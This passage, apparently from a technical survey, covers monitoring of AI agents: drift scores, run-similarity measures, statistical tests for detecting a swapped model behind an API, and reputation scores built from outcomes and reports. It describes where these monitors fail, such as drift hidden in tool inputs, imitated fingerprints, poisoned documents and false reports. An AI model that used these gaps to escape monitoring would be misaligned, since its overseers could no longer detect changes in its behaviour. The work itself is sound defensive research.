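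*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) builds a drift score around this divergence. The system records an agent's tool mix when the agent receives its permissions, and never updates that record. In one simulation with six tools, the share of safe reads and queries fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, while moderately risky writes and sends rose from 20% to 70%. No action broke a rule, so a filter that checked each action against a list of forbidden ones raised no alarm. The divergence from the record rose from 0.15 to 0.24. The first figure is a reason for caution, because Fernandez describes the early behaviour as a close match to the record, yet it scored more than half as much as the drifted behaviour.

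A divergence treats all tools alike, so a new calendar tool counts as much as a new deletion tool. Fernandez tries to correct this by giving every tool a risk score, from 0.10 for a safe read to 0.90 for risky delegation. The total score is 40% divergence, 35% average risk and 25% change in how many levels deep the agent delegates work. But average risk doesn't compare the agent with its past, so an agent that never changes still scores above zero. Averaging also gives rare events little weight. If an agent with an average risk of 0.25 starts to use the riskiest tool in 2% of its actions, its total score rises by less than 0.01, while the alarm level is 0.20.

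In the simulation above, the total crossed 0.20 about 206 steps after the drift began. Fernandez leaves testing on agents run by a live language model to future work.

### Order and inputs

All the measures of the tool mix ignore the order of actions. If the code reviewer normally reads a file, runs the tests and then writes its changes, its mix stays identical when it starts writing the changes before reading the file or running the tests.

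Edit distance is the natural measure here. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, converts it to a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

Moving the write from the end to the beginning takes one deletion and one insertion, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

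Yagubyan used this score to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs of the same task. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each, with tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The average similarity between two runs of the same task by the same model was 0.87. It ranged from 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, and was lower for ambiguous requests (0.79) than for clear ones (0.89). So a score of 0.87 against a trusted run may mean that nothing has changed. The evaluator should first compare trusted runs with one another, then check whether new runs differ from the trusted runs more than the trusted runs differ from each other.

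The inputs to the tools varied more. Yagubyan scored the similarity between two calls as the number of settings they share divided by the number of distinct settings across both, and the average was 0.69. The final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases.

Combinations of model and task with steady tool sequences were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for those with less steady sequences. Variation in the tool inputs had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That conclusion suits an experiment in which nobody was trying to do harm, but someone who is may change only the inputs. For example, writing to a comment file and writing to a password file look the same in a sequence of tool names.

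Yagubyan also suggests checking only the first two calls against a reference, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. But those were runs of an unchanged agent, so the figure is no reason to expect an untrustworthy agent to differ from the reference in its first two calls. The check would miss an agent compromised by a poisoned document it opens at step six.

Edit distance also counts two calls with different names as different even if they do the same thing. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) instead compares actions by meaning, using a language model trained to detect when one sentence follows from another. Two actions count as equivalent if each follows from the other, and as different if they contradict each other. The method also includes how far later steps diverge, giving less weight to steps further ahead. This removes some harmless differences,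 but it relies on another model to identify which actions are equivalent.

Similarity can also be too high because the task leaves no choice. For example, any agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which aims to detect models trained on another model's output, therefore excludes the tools that every successful model used on a task and measures agreement only on the optional ones, such as a booking lookup. In a controlled experiment using the full method, the trained model's similarity to the model that supplied its training data rose, while its similarity to an unrelated model fell. Ordinary measures rose for both, presumably because the trained model had become better at the tasks.

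Even so, when Yang and colleagues compared models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores all fell within a narrow range, from 71.5% to 84.3%. Kimi-K2, from a different company, scored 82.7%, close to Claude Opus 4.1's 83.0%. An evaluator who saw only that score could easily mistake Kimi-K2 for the baseline model.

### Learned embeddings

Counts and edit distances are of little use for free text, such as the code reviewer's comments, because two sound answers may share few words. An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, which are usually compared using cosine similarity.

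How well cosine similarity works depends on the embedding model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 measures on 19 models, using pairs of sentences of known similarity. Ten of the models spread their embeddings fairly evenly over the available directions. For these, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the known similarities by only 0.001. The other nine concentrated most of the variation in a few directions, which can make even unrelated sentences look similar. For these, the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055. Most of that gain came from comparing the rank order of the numbers in each embedding, which prevents a few very large numbers from dominating.

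Parupudi's simple check for crowding is to embed a varied set of texts and calculate what share of the total variance comes from the most variable entry in the embeddings. A model counts as crowded if that share is above 1%. Most general language models exceeded this threshold, but most models built for comparing texts did not. An evaluator can usually keep cosine similarity with a standard embedding model, but should run the check first when taking embeddings from inside an ordinary language model.

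For a whole run of an agent, the evaluator has to combine the embeddings of many steps, and a simple average hides the odd one out. If 19 steps have the same embedding and the twentieth is at right angles to it, the average still has a cosine similarity of 0.9986 with the normal embedding. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, found this in practice. Detectors working on averaged steps reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. (F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.)

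Advani's own system is a Siamese design like Zhu and Wang's, but it reads the steps in order and learns both to match a plan to its task and to reconstruct normal plans. It treats a plan it reconstructs badly as suspicious. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on runs into which a language model had inserted one to three wrong steps. The underlying figures imply about one false alarm for every 20 sound runs. It detected 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Performance fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten, because the system compresses runs of any length into 128 numbers.

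Trajectory Guard compares a run with its task and with normal plans in general, so it can flag a bad plan from an agent that has always made bad plans, but may miss a collaborator's switch from one sensible way of working to another. To detect that switch, the evaluator has to compare embeddings of current runs with those of the collaborator's own trusted runs. If there are many runs from each period, the evaluator can compare the two distributions of embeddings using energy distance or maximum mean discrepancy, which are also used to test whether the same model is still answering.

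*Divergent Paths* (2026) compares new runs with past failures as well as past successes. The method embeds each action and the response to it, then builds one average for past runs of a task that passed and another for runs that failed. By comparing a new run with both averages, it can classify the run before it finishes. A run that differs from every earlier success counts against the agent only if it also resembles the failures, so the method avoids penalising some harmless novelty. However, the evaluator needs recorded failures for each task, and a collaborator that was sound throughout the trusted period will have produced few.

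An embedding keeps only the features of a text or run that its training made important. Rath suspects that embedding similarity scores are less sensitive to subtle changes of meaning than a human judge. The scores are also hard to explain. A team can trace a chi-squared result of 23.3 to 20 extra writes, but it can't work out which comments to read from a fall in cosine similarity from 0.93 to 0.88. Researchers also use embedding drift to look for models with hidden triggers, where the evaluator may not know what change to expect.

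## Testing whether the same model is still answering

An evaluator that can only exchange messages with a collaborator can't see which model writes the answers. Suppose an outside supplier runs the code reviewer, using a model it rents from a commercial provider. Either company could change the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt) or the computers it runs on, and the address and product name would stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases from 2025. Rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on three occasions. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

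The evaluator can ask whether today's answers come from the same source as those from the trusted period. This question is narrower than whether the collaborator deserves trust, and there are good statistical tools for answering it.

### Two sets of answers

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and software then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A single unfamiliar answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. The evaluator needs a set of answers from the trusted period and a set of new ones to run a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

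Energy distance is one measure of how far apart the two sets are:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old answer and a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If nothing has changed, a new answer is about as far from an old one as two old answers are from each other, so the energy distance is close to zero. For example, suppose the team has the code reviewer count the problems in the same file four times in the trusted month and four times now. The old counts are 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the new ones are 6, 7, 7 and 8. On average, an old count and a new one differ by 3, and two counts from the same period differ by 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. When the answers are text, the evaluator measures the distances between their embeddings instead.

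A permutation test then shows whether 4 is a large value:

1. Put all eight counts in one pool and ignore which are old.

2. Split the pool at random into two groups of four and calculate the energy distance between them.

3. Repeat this many times.

4. Find the share of splits with an energy distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the model is unchanged, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any other. Of the 70 possible splits here, only the real one and its mirror image reach a distance of 4, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it does need independent answers. It also needs enough data. With three counts from each period, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so even a complete change of model couldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

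Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a close relative of energy distance that uses similarities:

MMD² = (average similarity between two old answers) + (average similarity between two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between an old answer and a new one)

The kernel, the rule that scores how similar two actions are, determines which changes affect MMD². If the kernel is 1 when two actions use the same tool and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each tool's share of the actions before and after. When the code reviewer's mix of reads, test runs and writes goes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), MMD² is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a kernel that compares text character by character, a new greeting would also affect MMD², even if the agent used its tools exactly as before.

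### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses energy distance to detect changes at an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model. The system sends the endpoint a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all, and converts the answers to embeddings, which form a fingerprint. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first by adding up the energy distances over all the prompts and running a permutation test. It combines the successive p-values using e-values, which accumulate evidence over time, and declares a change when the total passes a preset limit.

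To validate the system, the group hosted models themselves, took hourly fingerprints and made one change at a time:

- a different model family (Qwen to Llama)
- a newer version (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3)
- different software for running the model
- lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run
- a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7

Stability Monitor detected the first four changes at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect the temperature change. At one fingerprint every four hours, the model would give slightly altered answers for three days before an alarm. Leshin and colleagues saw no false alarms before the changes, but they had taken only a few fingerprints by then. They don't report a false-alarm rate or the number of trials for each change.

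On live services, results varied widely between providers of the same model. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of Kimi-K2 at one provider, DeepInfra, triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout. An alarm on an endpoint like DeepInfra's carries almost no information because there is no steady baseline. In December, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

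Each provider's fingerprints of Kimi-K2 were also closer to one another than to any other provider's. An evaluator that knows the possible hosts can therefore work out which one is answering. Leshin and colleagues also compare each provider with the pooled answers of all the others.

Stability Monitor makes the newest fingerprint its baseline after every change event, which suits an engineer who wants a log of changes. An evaluator concerned with trust should also keep the original fingerprint, because nobody has checked the work of whatever is now answering.

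### Log probabilities

Some providers return log probabilities with an answer, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. They contain much more information than the single token chosen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The method therefore averages each candidate's value over repeated requests, takes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and applies a permutation test.

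The group tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Some had extra training, some had some of their weights removed, and others had random noise added. The group measured the method's performance by AUC, the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a set of algebra questions reached 0.878, and Model Equality Testing (MET), an earlier method that applies MMD to the text of answers, reached 0.670. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so tracking's clear advantage over the questions is its lower price. Hourly tracking would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for MET. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, and each comparison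 in the tests used ten new samples, so a full comparison would take ten hours.

The method could detect a single step of ordinary extra training. It had more trouble detecting LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the original weights instead of changing them directly. One LoRA step changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only when the score exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations, but no provider confirmed one. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, there is no way to calculate a false-alarm rate for real services.

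The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* is much more pessimistic. It concludes that random variation in how servers run a model defeats methods based on log probabilities, and that tests on text need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of reference. An evaluator that compares an endpoint with its own earlier outputs can average out the random variation. If the evaluator instead compares the endpoint with a copy of the advertised model on its own machines, it also picks up lasting differences in hardware and software, which can look like a different model. Baseline comparison is usually of the first, easier kind, provided the evaluator started recording early enough.

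### Questions on a knife edge

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection*, needs only the first token of each answer. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. A small change to the model doesn't affect the output if one token is clearly ahead, but if two tokens are tied, even the smallest change can break the tie, so that a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one. Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts border inputs. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears when there is a single leading token and grows without limit when there is a tie, for almost every direction in which the model's weights can change.

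Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and variation between runs make them fairly common in practice. To find them, B3IT sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different answers as border inputs. It then samples each one 50 times for the reference and three times at each later check.

In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of samples and not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so a single border input would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of checks. B3IT reduces this problem by averaging over five border inputs. The chance that all five each give a single token in all three samples is about 0.1%.

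With five inputs and three samples per input, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. It detected a single step of extra training with an AUC of 0.87. MET reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The group found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the evaluator may have to search for new ones after every change, whereas Stability Monitor can keep using the same prompts.

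### Which tool the model prefers

Services for agents sometimes return a tool call with no text around it, and providers often add their own instructions to a customer's request, which changes the wording of the answers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore tests which tool a model picks when several would do the job. For example, one probe asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers three calendar tools with different names. The tools appear in random order, and their descriptions have the same length and structure, so the choice reflects the model's own preference. AgentProv runs 20 such probes 50 times each and compares how often each tool is chosen, using MMD with the same-tool kernel. The permutation test shuffles answers only within each probe.

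AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. MET did equally well. The methods differed when five unchanged models were tested with each of three added system messages: a blank space, a standard sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases (7%), and MET did so in ten (67%). The blank space alone triggered MET for three of the five models. With only 15 cases, AgentProv's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 32%, but the gap between the two methods is large.

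Whether those ten alarms count as errors depends on what the test is for. The group wanted to know whether a provider had substituted the model, so they counted a reaction to new instructions as an error. A team that relies on a code reviewer may care a lot if someone has rewritten its instructions, but AgentProv is designed not to react to that change. Such a team would do better to run a text-based test as well. The team can also compare the number of input tokens the provider bills with its own count for the same message. If the billed number is consistently higher, that suggests hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter in this way and found that 44% departed from the model's official format.

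AgentProv also works less well when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. It detected GPT-4o-mini substituting for GPT-4o when 40% of requests still went to GPT-4o, but not when 50% did. This is because, when half of the requests go to the real model, each share moves only half as far from the reference, so the squared distance in MMD falls to a quarter.

| Test | What the evaluator must receive | Effort | Sensitivity | Errors |
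|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short requests per fingerprint | New software or precision at the next fingerprint; temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 after 18 | No published false-alarm rate |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One request an hour, $0.14 a year | One step of ordinary extra training | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | First token, at temperature zero | 15 requests per test, $2.20 a year for hourly tests | AUC 0.87 for one step of extra training | AUC 0.90 |
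| AgentProv | Tool calls | 1,000 requests, under $1 per test | All 630 pairs of models; missed a half-and-half mix | 0 of 36 false alarms; 1 of 15 with added instructions |

The errors in the table come from different sets of models and changes, so they can't be used to rank the tests. A team could reasonably run one of the two cheap tests all the time and use a larger one to investigate an alarm.

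### Recognising an agent from conversation

A collaborator may notice or refuse odd requests, such as a single letter. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses ordinary conversation instead. It defines an agent as a model together with its system prompt, and tests whether two conversations come from the same agent. A second language model conducts the conversations and steers them to set topics. A neural network then takes the agent's side of each conversation and scores how likely the two are to come from the same agent.

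The network was trained on conversations with agents using 15 system prompts and tested on agents using five new ones. The agents in each comparison used the same model, so only their hidden system prompts could distinguish them. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50.

White and colleagues count a correct match as a success, while an evaluator is looking for a mismatch, so the published error rates have to be reinterpreted. At one setting for 50 conversations, the test correctly matched 76.1% of matching agents and wrongly matched 7.3% of different ones. An evaluator using it to detect replacements would therefore miss 7.3% of them and raise a false alarm for 23.9% of unchanged agents. With one conversation each, the evaluator would miss 9.5% of replacements and raise a false alarm for 63.3% of unchanged agents. This makes the method a poor basis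 for ending a collaboration after a single odd exchange. It also becomes less accurate later in long conversations.

Small edits to the instructions are harder to detect. In a related experiment, the group trained classifiers to distinguish a system prompt from an altered version. Accuracy was nearly 99% when the altered version was a short summary, but below 80% when it was a paraphrase that kept the meaning. This is fairly reassuring for an evaluator, since a paraphrase should matter less than new instructions, but adding a single sentence can also give the model a new instruction.

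White and colleagues then tried the method on five airlines' customer-service assistants, removing the airlines' names and disguising the destinations and flight details. The AUC was 0.87 with single conversations and 0.93 with 50. Telling different airlines' assistants apart is probably easier than noticing that one airline has edited its own, since different companies also have different policies, procedures and perhaps models.

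Identifying only the model is easier still. A classifier using word patterns and punctuation picked the right model out of six with 98% accuracy, although it needed labelled conversations with each of the six for training.

### The model inside a coding agent

A coding agent produces little conversation, and what it does depends partly on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe LIDAR, which identifies the model from how it carries out tasks. The developer runs the harness on a local machine and only the model is remote, so the evaluator can record file edits and test results directly.

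LIDAR sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- In the first task, the agent fixes a bug. One version also tells it to run a check before finishing, and the other leaves that decision to the agent.

- In the second, the agent runs some tests and fixes another bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent simply tries again, looks for the cause or changes the code.

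- In the third, the agent follows a written specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the specification, and the agent has to choose between them.

The six runs give 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its work after the last edit and whether it really ran a successful test when it claimed to have. LIDAR compares these with records of known models, giving less weight to measurements that normally vary a lot between runs of the same model. It needs separate records for each harness because the same model can behave differently in different harnesses.

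The group tested 24 models in three harnesses. For each model and harness, it used 15 sets of six runs to build LIDAR's records and another 15 sets to test it. When the answer was always one of the 24 models, LIDAR identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with about 4% by chance. When the group added models that LIDAR had no record of, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, fell to about 80%. The lower figure is the better guide for evaluators who suspect a swap, because they usually can't be sure that the replacement is in their library.

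### What follows from a change of model

These tests react to many harmless events. Parasail's alarm came from a failed machine, and Together AI announced its switch publicly. A hijacked account, a cheap substitute and a new set of processors can all change the distribution of answers, so an alarm raises the probability of each but doesn't show which occurred. Changes also seem routine. The log-probability study found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Wang and colleagues caution that even a statistically significant result from AgentProv does not prove substitution or misconduct.

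An alarm means that the trusted record may have come from a system that is no longer in use. The engineer would therefore need to supervise the code reviewer again, and make a new record only after finding its work sound.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. Stability Monitor took 17 fingerprints before it detected the change of temperature, and a provider can imitate a fingerprint. In their survey of ways to identify models, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such conclusions as generally probabilistic, without the guarantee that cryptography can give.

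Knowing for certain which model is answering would not show how it is behaving. *AI Identity* makes this point about provenance, the record of where an agent came from and how its makers built it. Provenance can't establish why the agent acts as it does, or whether its actions match what its user intended. Like Nguyen and Husain's configuration check, these tests are little help against prompt injection. If an AI code reviewer opened a document containing malicious instructions, it would still pass every test in a new session while writing to the wrong files in the session where it read the document.

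## Reputation scores built from outcomes and reports

A collaborator can pass every test that checks which model is answering and still do bad work, so the evaluator also needs to track how the work turns out. A reputation score turns a record of good and bad outcomes into one number. The outcomes can come from the evaluator's own dealings with the collaborator or from other people's reports. Unlike a drift score, a reputation score distinguishes improvement from decline.

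### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for electronic commerce that needs only two counts. After r good outcomes and s bad ones,

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The formula treats the collaborator's true success rate, x, as unknown. Before there is any evidence, every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r successes and s failures, the probability of each value is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ˢ. These probabilities form a Beta distribution, and the score is its mean. A collaborator with no history therefore scores 0.5, one success raises the score to 0.67, and ten successes raise it to 0.92.

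Suppose the code reviewer completed 100 reviews in the supervised month, 95 of them sound. Its score is 96 ÷ 102, or 0.94. It then fails ten reviews in a row, and its score falls to 96 ÷ 112, or 0.86. A reviewer with a true failure rate of 5% would have about a one in ten trillion chance of failing ten reviews in a row, yet the score has dropped by less than a tenth. It would take 91 consecutive failures to bring the score below 0.5.

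The score reacts slowly because the Beta model is static, meaning that it assumes each collaborator has one fixed probability of success (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Under that assumption, an outcome from last year is as informative as one from this morning. An evaluator watching for a change in behaviour can't assume that the probability is fixed.

### Forgetting old outcomes

A common remedy is to multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the latest review has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the score never uses more than ten reviews' worth of evidence.

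For a reviewer that succeeds 95% of the time, the good and bad counts settle at around 9.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 10.5 ÷ 12, or 0.88. After ten failures in a row, the good count falls to 3.3 and the bad count rises to 6.7, so the score is 4.3 ÷ 12, or 0.36. The score drops below 0.5 at the seventh failure.

| Forgetting factor | Usual score | After ten failures in a row | Failures in a row to fall below 0.5 | Standard deviation from chance alone |
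|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 1,000 reviews | 0.95 | 0.94 | 901 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 64 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 13 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.042 |

As the last column shows, a score that discounts old reviews quickly also moves a lot when the reviewer's behaviour hasn't changed. With a factor of 0.9, two failures within eight reviews of each other push the score below 0.8. About a third of an honest reviewer's failures are followed by another within eight reviews, so a threshold of 0.8 would raise a false alarm roughly once every 60 reviews. The score also cannot exceed 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 would reject even a collaborator that never fails.

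Wang and colleagues, who treat trust as a prediction of good service, set the forgetting factor from the data. Their method uses the collaborator's past record to predict the next outcomes, then keeps more of that record when the predictions are accurate and discards more when they are wrong. They tested it on five Amazon sellers with between 60 and 452 ratings each. The average prediction error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor, on a scale where one star is worth 0.25. The gain in accuracy is negligible, and both methods were wrong by more than a star on average, but the new method avoids the trial and error needed to find the best fixed factor (0.82). Change-point statistics, which accumulate evidence over time that behaviour has changed, are another way to balance fast detection against sensitivity to noise.

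### Lifetime scores and fixed references

As a reviewer's honest record grows, each new failure counts for less in a lifetime score but becomes stronger evidence in a comparison with a fixed reference. The comparison improves because a longer trusted record gives a more precise estimate of the normal failure rate. For example, trusted records of 1 failure in 20 tasks and 40 in 800 both give a failure rate of 5%. But if the reviewer's true rate is at the upper limit of its likely range, three failures in a row have a probability of about 1% with the shorter record and only 0.03% with the longer one.

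Forgetting makes the score respond faster to recent behaviour, but it also erases the earlier behaviour needed for comparison. If the reviewer's failure rate triples to 15%, its score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 settles at about 0.79. A reviewer that has always failed 15% of its tasks has the same score, so the score alone can't show whether a reviewer has changed.

The evaluator can solve this by storing the score from the trusted month and dividing later scores by it. Zhu and Wang first define a trusted collaborator this way. After the ten failures, the ratio is 0.91 for the lifetime score and 0.41 for the score with forgetting. With a limit of 0.85, only the score with forgetting would raise an alarm.

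### Using other people's reports

Another team may have worked with the same code reviewer for months. That team's report on the reviewer could save the evaluator a lot of checking, if the report is honest and the two teams use the reviewer for similar work.

The evaluator needs to know how much evidence is behind a report. One good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give a Beta score of 0.5, but the second is much better evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a certainty as well as a probability. They draw a flat line to represent total ignorance, and define certainty as the area under the Beta distribution's curve and above that line. The certainty is about 0.19 for one good outcome in two and about 0.82 for 100 in 200. For a fixed number of outcomes, it is lowest when half are good.

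They then discount each report according to how much the evaluator trusts the reporter. The arithmetic is easiest with an alternative measure of certainty, (r + s) ÷ (r + s + 2), which they attribute to Jøsang. Suppose the other team reports 38 sound reviews and 2 failures, and its eight earlier reports all proved accurate.

1. The report's certainty is 40 ÷ 42. Splitting it in proportion to the outcomes gives 0.905 belief that the reviewer is good and 0.048 belief that it is bad. The remaining 0.048 is uncertainty.

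2. The evaluator's belief in the other team is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

3. Multiplying both beliefs about the reviewer by 0.8 gives 0.724 and 0.038. Uncertainty rises to 0.238.

4. Converting these figures back into counts gives 6.1 good outcomes and 0.3 bad ones.

The 40 reported reviews therefore count as about six. If the evaluator has itself seen three sound reviews and one failure, adding the discounted report raises the reviewer's score from 0.67 to 0.81. Without the discount, the score would rise to 0.91. The discount also limits the effect of exaggeration. Even if the other team claimed a million reviews, its report could not count for more than eight, the number of accurate reports behind it.

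Once the evaluator has enough outcomes of its own, it can grade the reporter:

accuracy = 1 − √((x − m)² + v)

Here x is the share of good outcomes the evaluator found, and m and v are the mean and variance of the Beta distribution in the report. If the evaluator finds only half the reviews sound, the report of 38 in 40 has an accuracy of 0.57. The evaluator then records the report as 0.57 of a good report and 0.43 of a bad one, scaling both down if either side had little evidence. This is lenient, because a team that always claimed 95% when the truth was 50% would still get more credit than blame.

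*TRAVOS*, a system by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), is stricter. It starts with the evaluator's own experience and uses reports when that experience is lacking, allowing for inaccurate ones. According to Wang and colleagues, it divides the possible success rates into intervals and measures a report's accuracy by how much of the reported distribution lies in the same interval as the evaluator's own result. With five equal intervals and an evaluator that found half the reviews sound, a report of 19 sound reviews in 40 has an accuracy of about 0.8, and the report of 38 in 40 almost zero.

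This strictness can penalise honest reporters. If the evaluator finds 59% of reviews sound and another team reports 61% from 10,000 reviews, the results fall on opposite sides of the 60% boundary, and the report's accuracy is only 0.02. Wang and colleagues also point out that TRAVOS assumes behaviour doesn't change over time. An evaluator looking for changed collaborators would have to drop that assumption, because a report can be accurate when written and wrong a month later.

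### False reports

Wang and colleagues simulated a reporter that turned dishonest. A service provider delivered good outcomes 90% of the time, and two reporters described it accurately for 50 rounds. One of them then began sending false reports with exaggerated amounts of evidence. The evaluator's estimate of the provider fell from 0.90 to 0.71, recovered to 0.88 in about five rounds, then slowly returned to 0.90. Trust in the dishonest reporter fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten rounds.

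The recovery depended on one honest reporter and plenty of first-hand evidence. In a companion simulation, the evaluator dealt with the provider 50 times in each round, and an evaluator with that much experience hardly needs reports. The lie must also have been crude, because under the accuracy formula trust can fall to 0.15 only if the reports are nearly the reverse of the truth. A reporter that claimed 70% for this provider would still have an accuracy of about 0.8.

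An evaluator that hasn't observed any outcomes itself can compare reports with one another. Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019) do this for connected vehicles in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*. A central broker groups the reports that agree, takes the largest group as the reference and lowers its trust in agents whose reports conflict with it. The broker can break ties by using hidden observers, which are trusted agents that take measurements without revealing their presence.

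In one simulation, two cars lied together to discredit a roadside sensor, without knowing that a third car was approaching. The broker identified both liars in about 70% of runs and at least one in about 80%. The attack succeeded in 6% to 12% of runs, depending on the threshold. Without the third car, the two liars would have outnumbered the one honest sensor, and the majority would have been wrong.

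Agents can also build each other's reputations by cooperating repeatedly. Müller and colleagues give less weight to repeated successes within the same group, because those outcomes are not independent.

### Returning under a new name

A collaborator can escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name. The Beta formula gives every new collaborator a score of 0.5, so any collaborator with a lower score gains by starting again. For example, the code reviewer has a score of 0.36 with forgetting after its ten failures, and its score would return to 0.5 if its supplier registered it under another name.

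The evaluator can make this less attractive by giving strangers a lower score. If it uses (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 10), a stranger starts at 0.1, but an honest newcomer needs eight successes in a row to reach 0.5. A better defence is to make new identities hard to obtain. In Müller and colleagues' design, vehicles change their public names often to protect their privacy, but the broker knows the permanent identity behind each name. The broker can carry a vehicle's reputation over to its new name and prevent Sybil attacks, in which one vehicle poses as several.

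Müller and colleagues don't measure the effect of this defence, but their figures for detecting misbehaviour in general give an idea of how much it could matter. In a simulation of traffic in Cologne, one setting caught about 45% of false reports and wrongly flagged about 10% of reports from honest vehicles. They then made a rough calculation of what would happen if the broker excluded any vehicle that had all the reports in a batch of three flagged. After 45 reports from each vehicle, this would remove 76.1% of misbehaving vehicles and 1.49% of honest ones.

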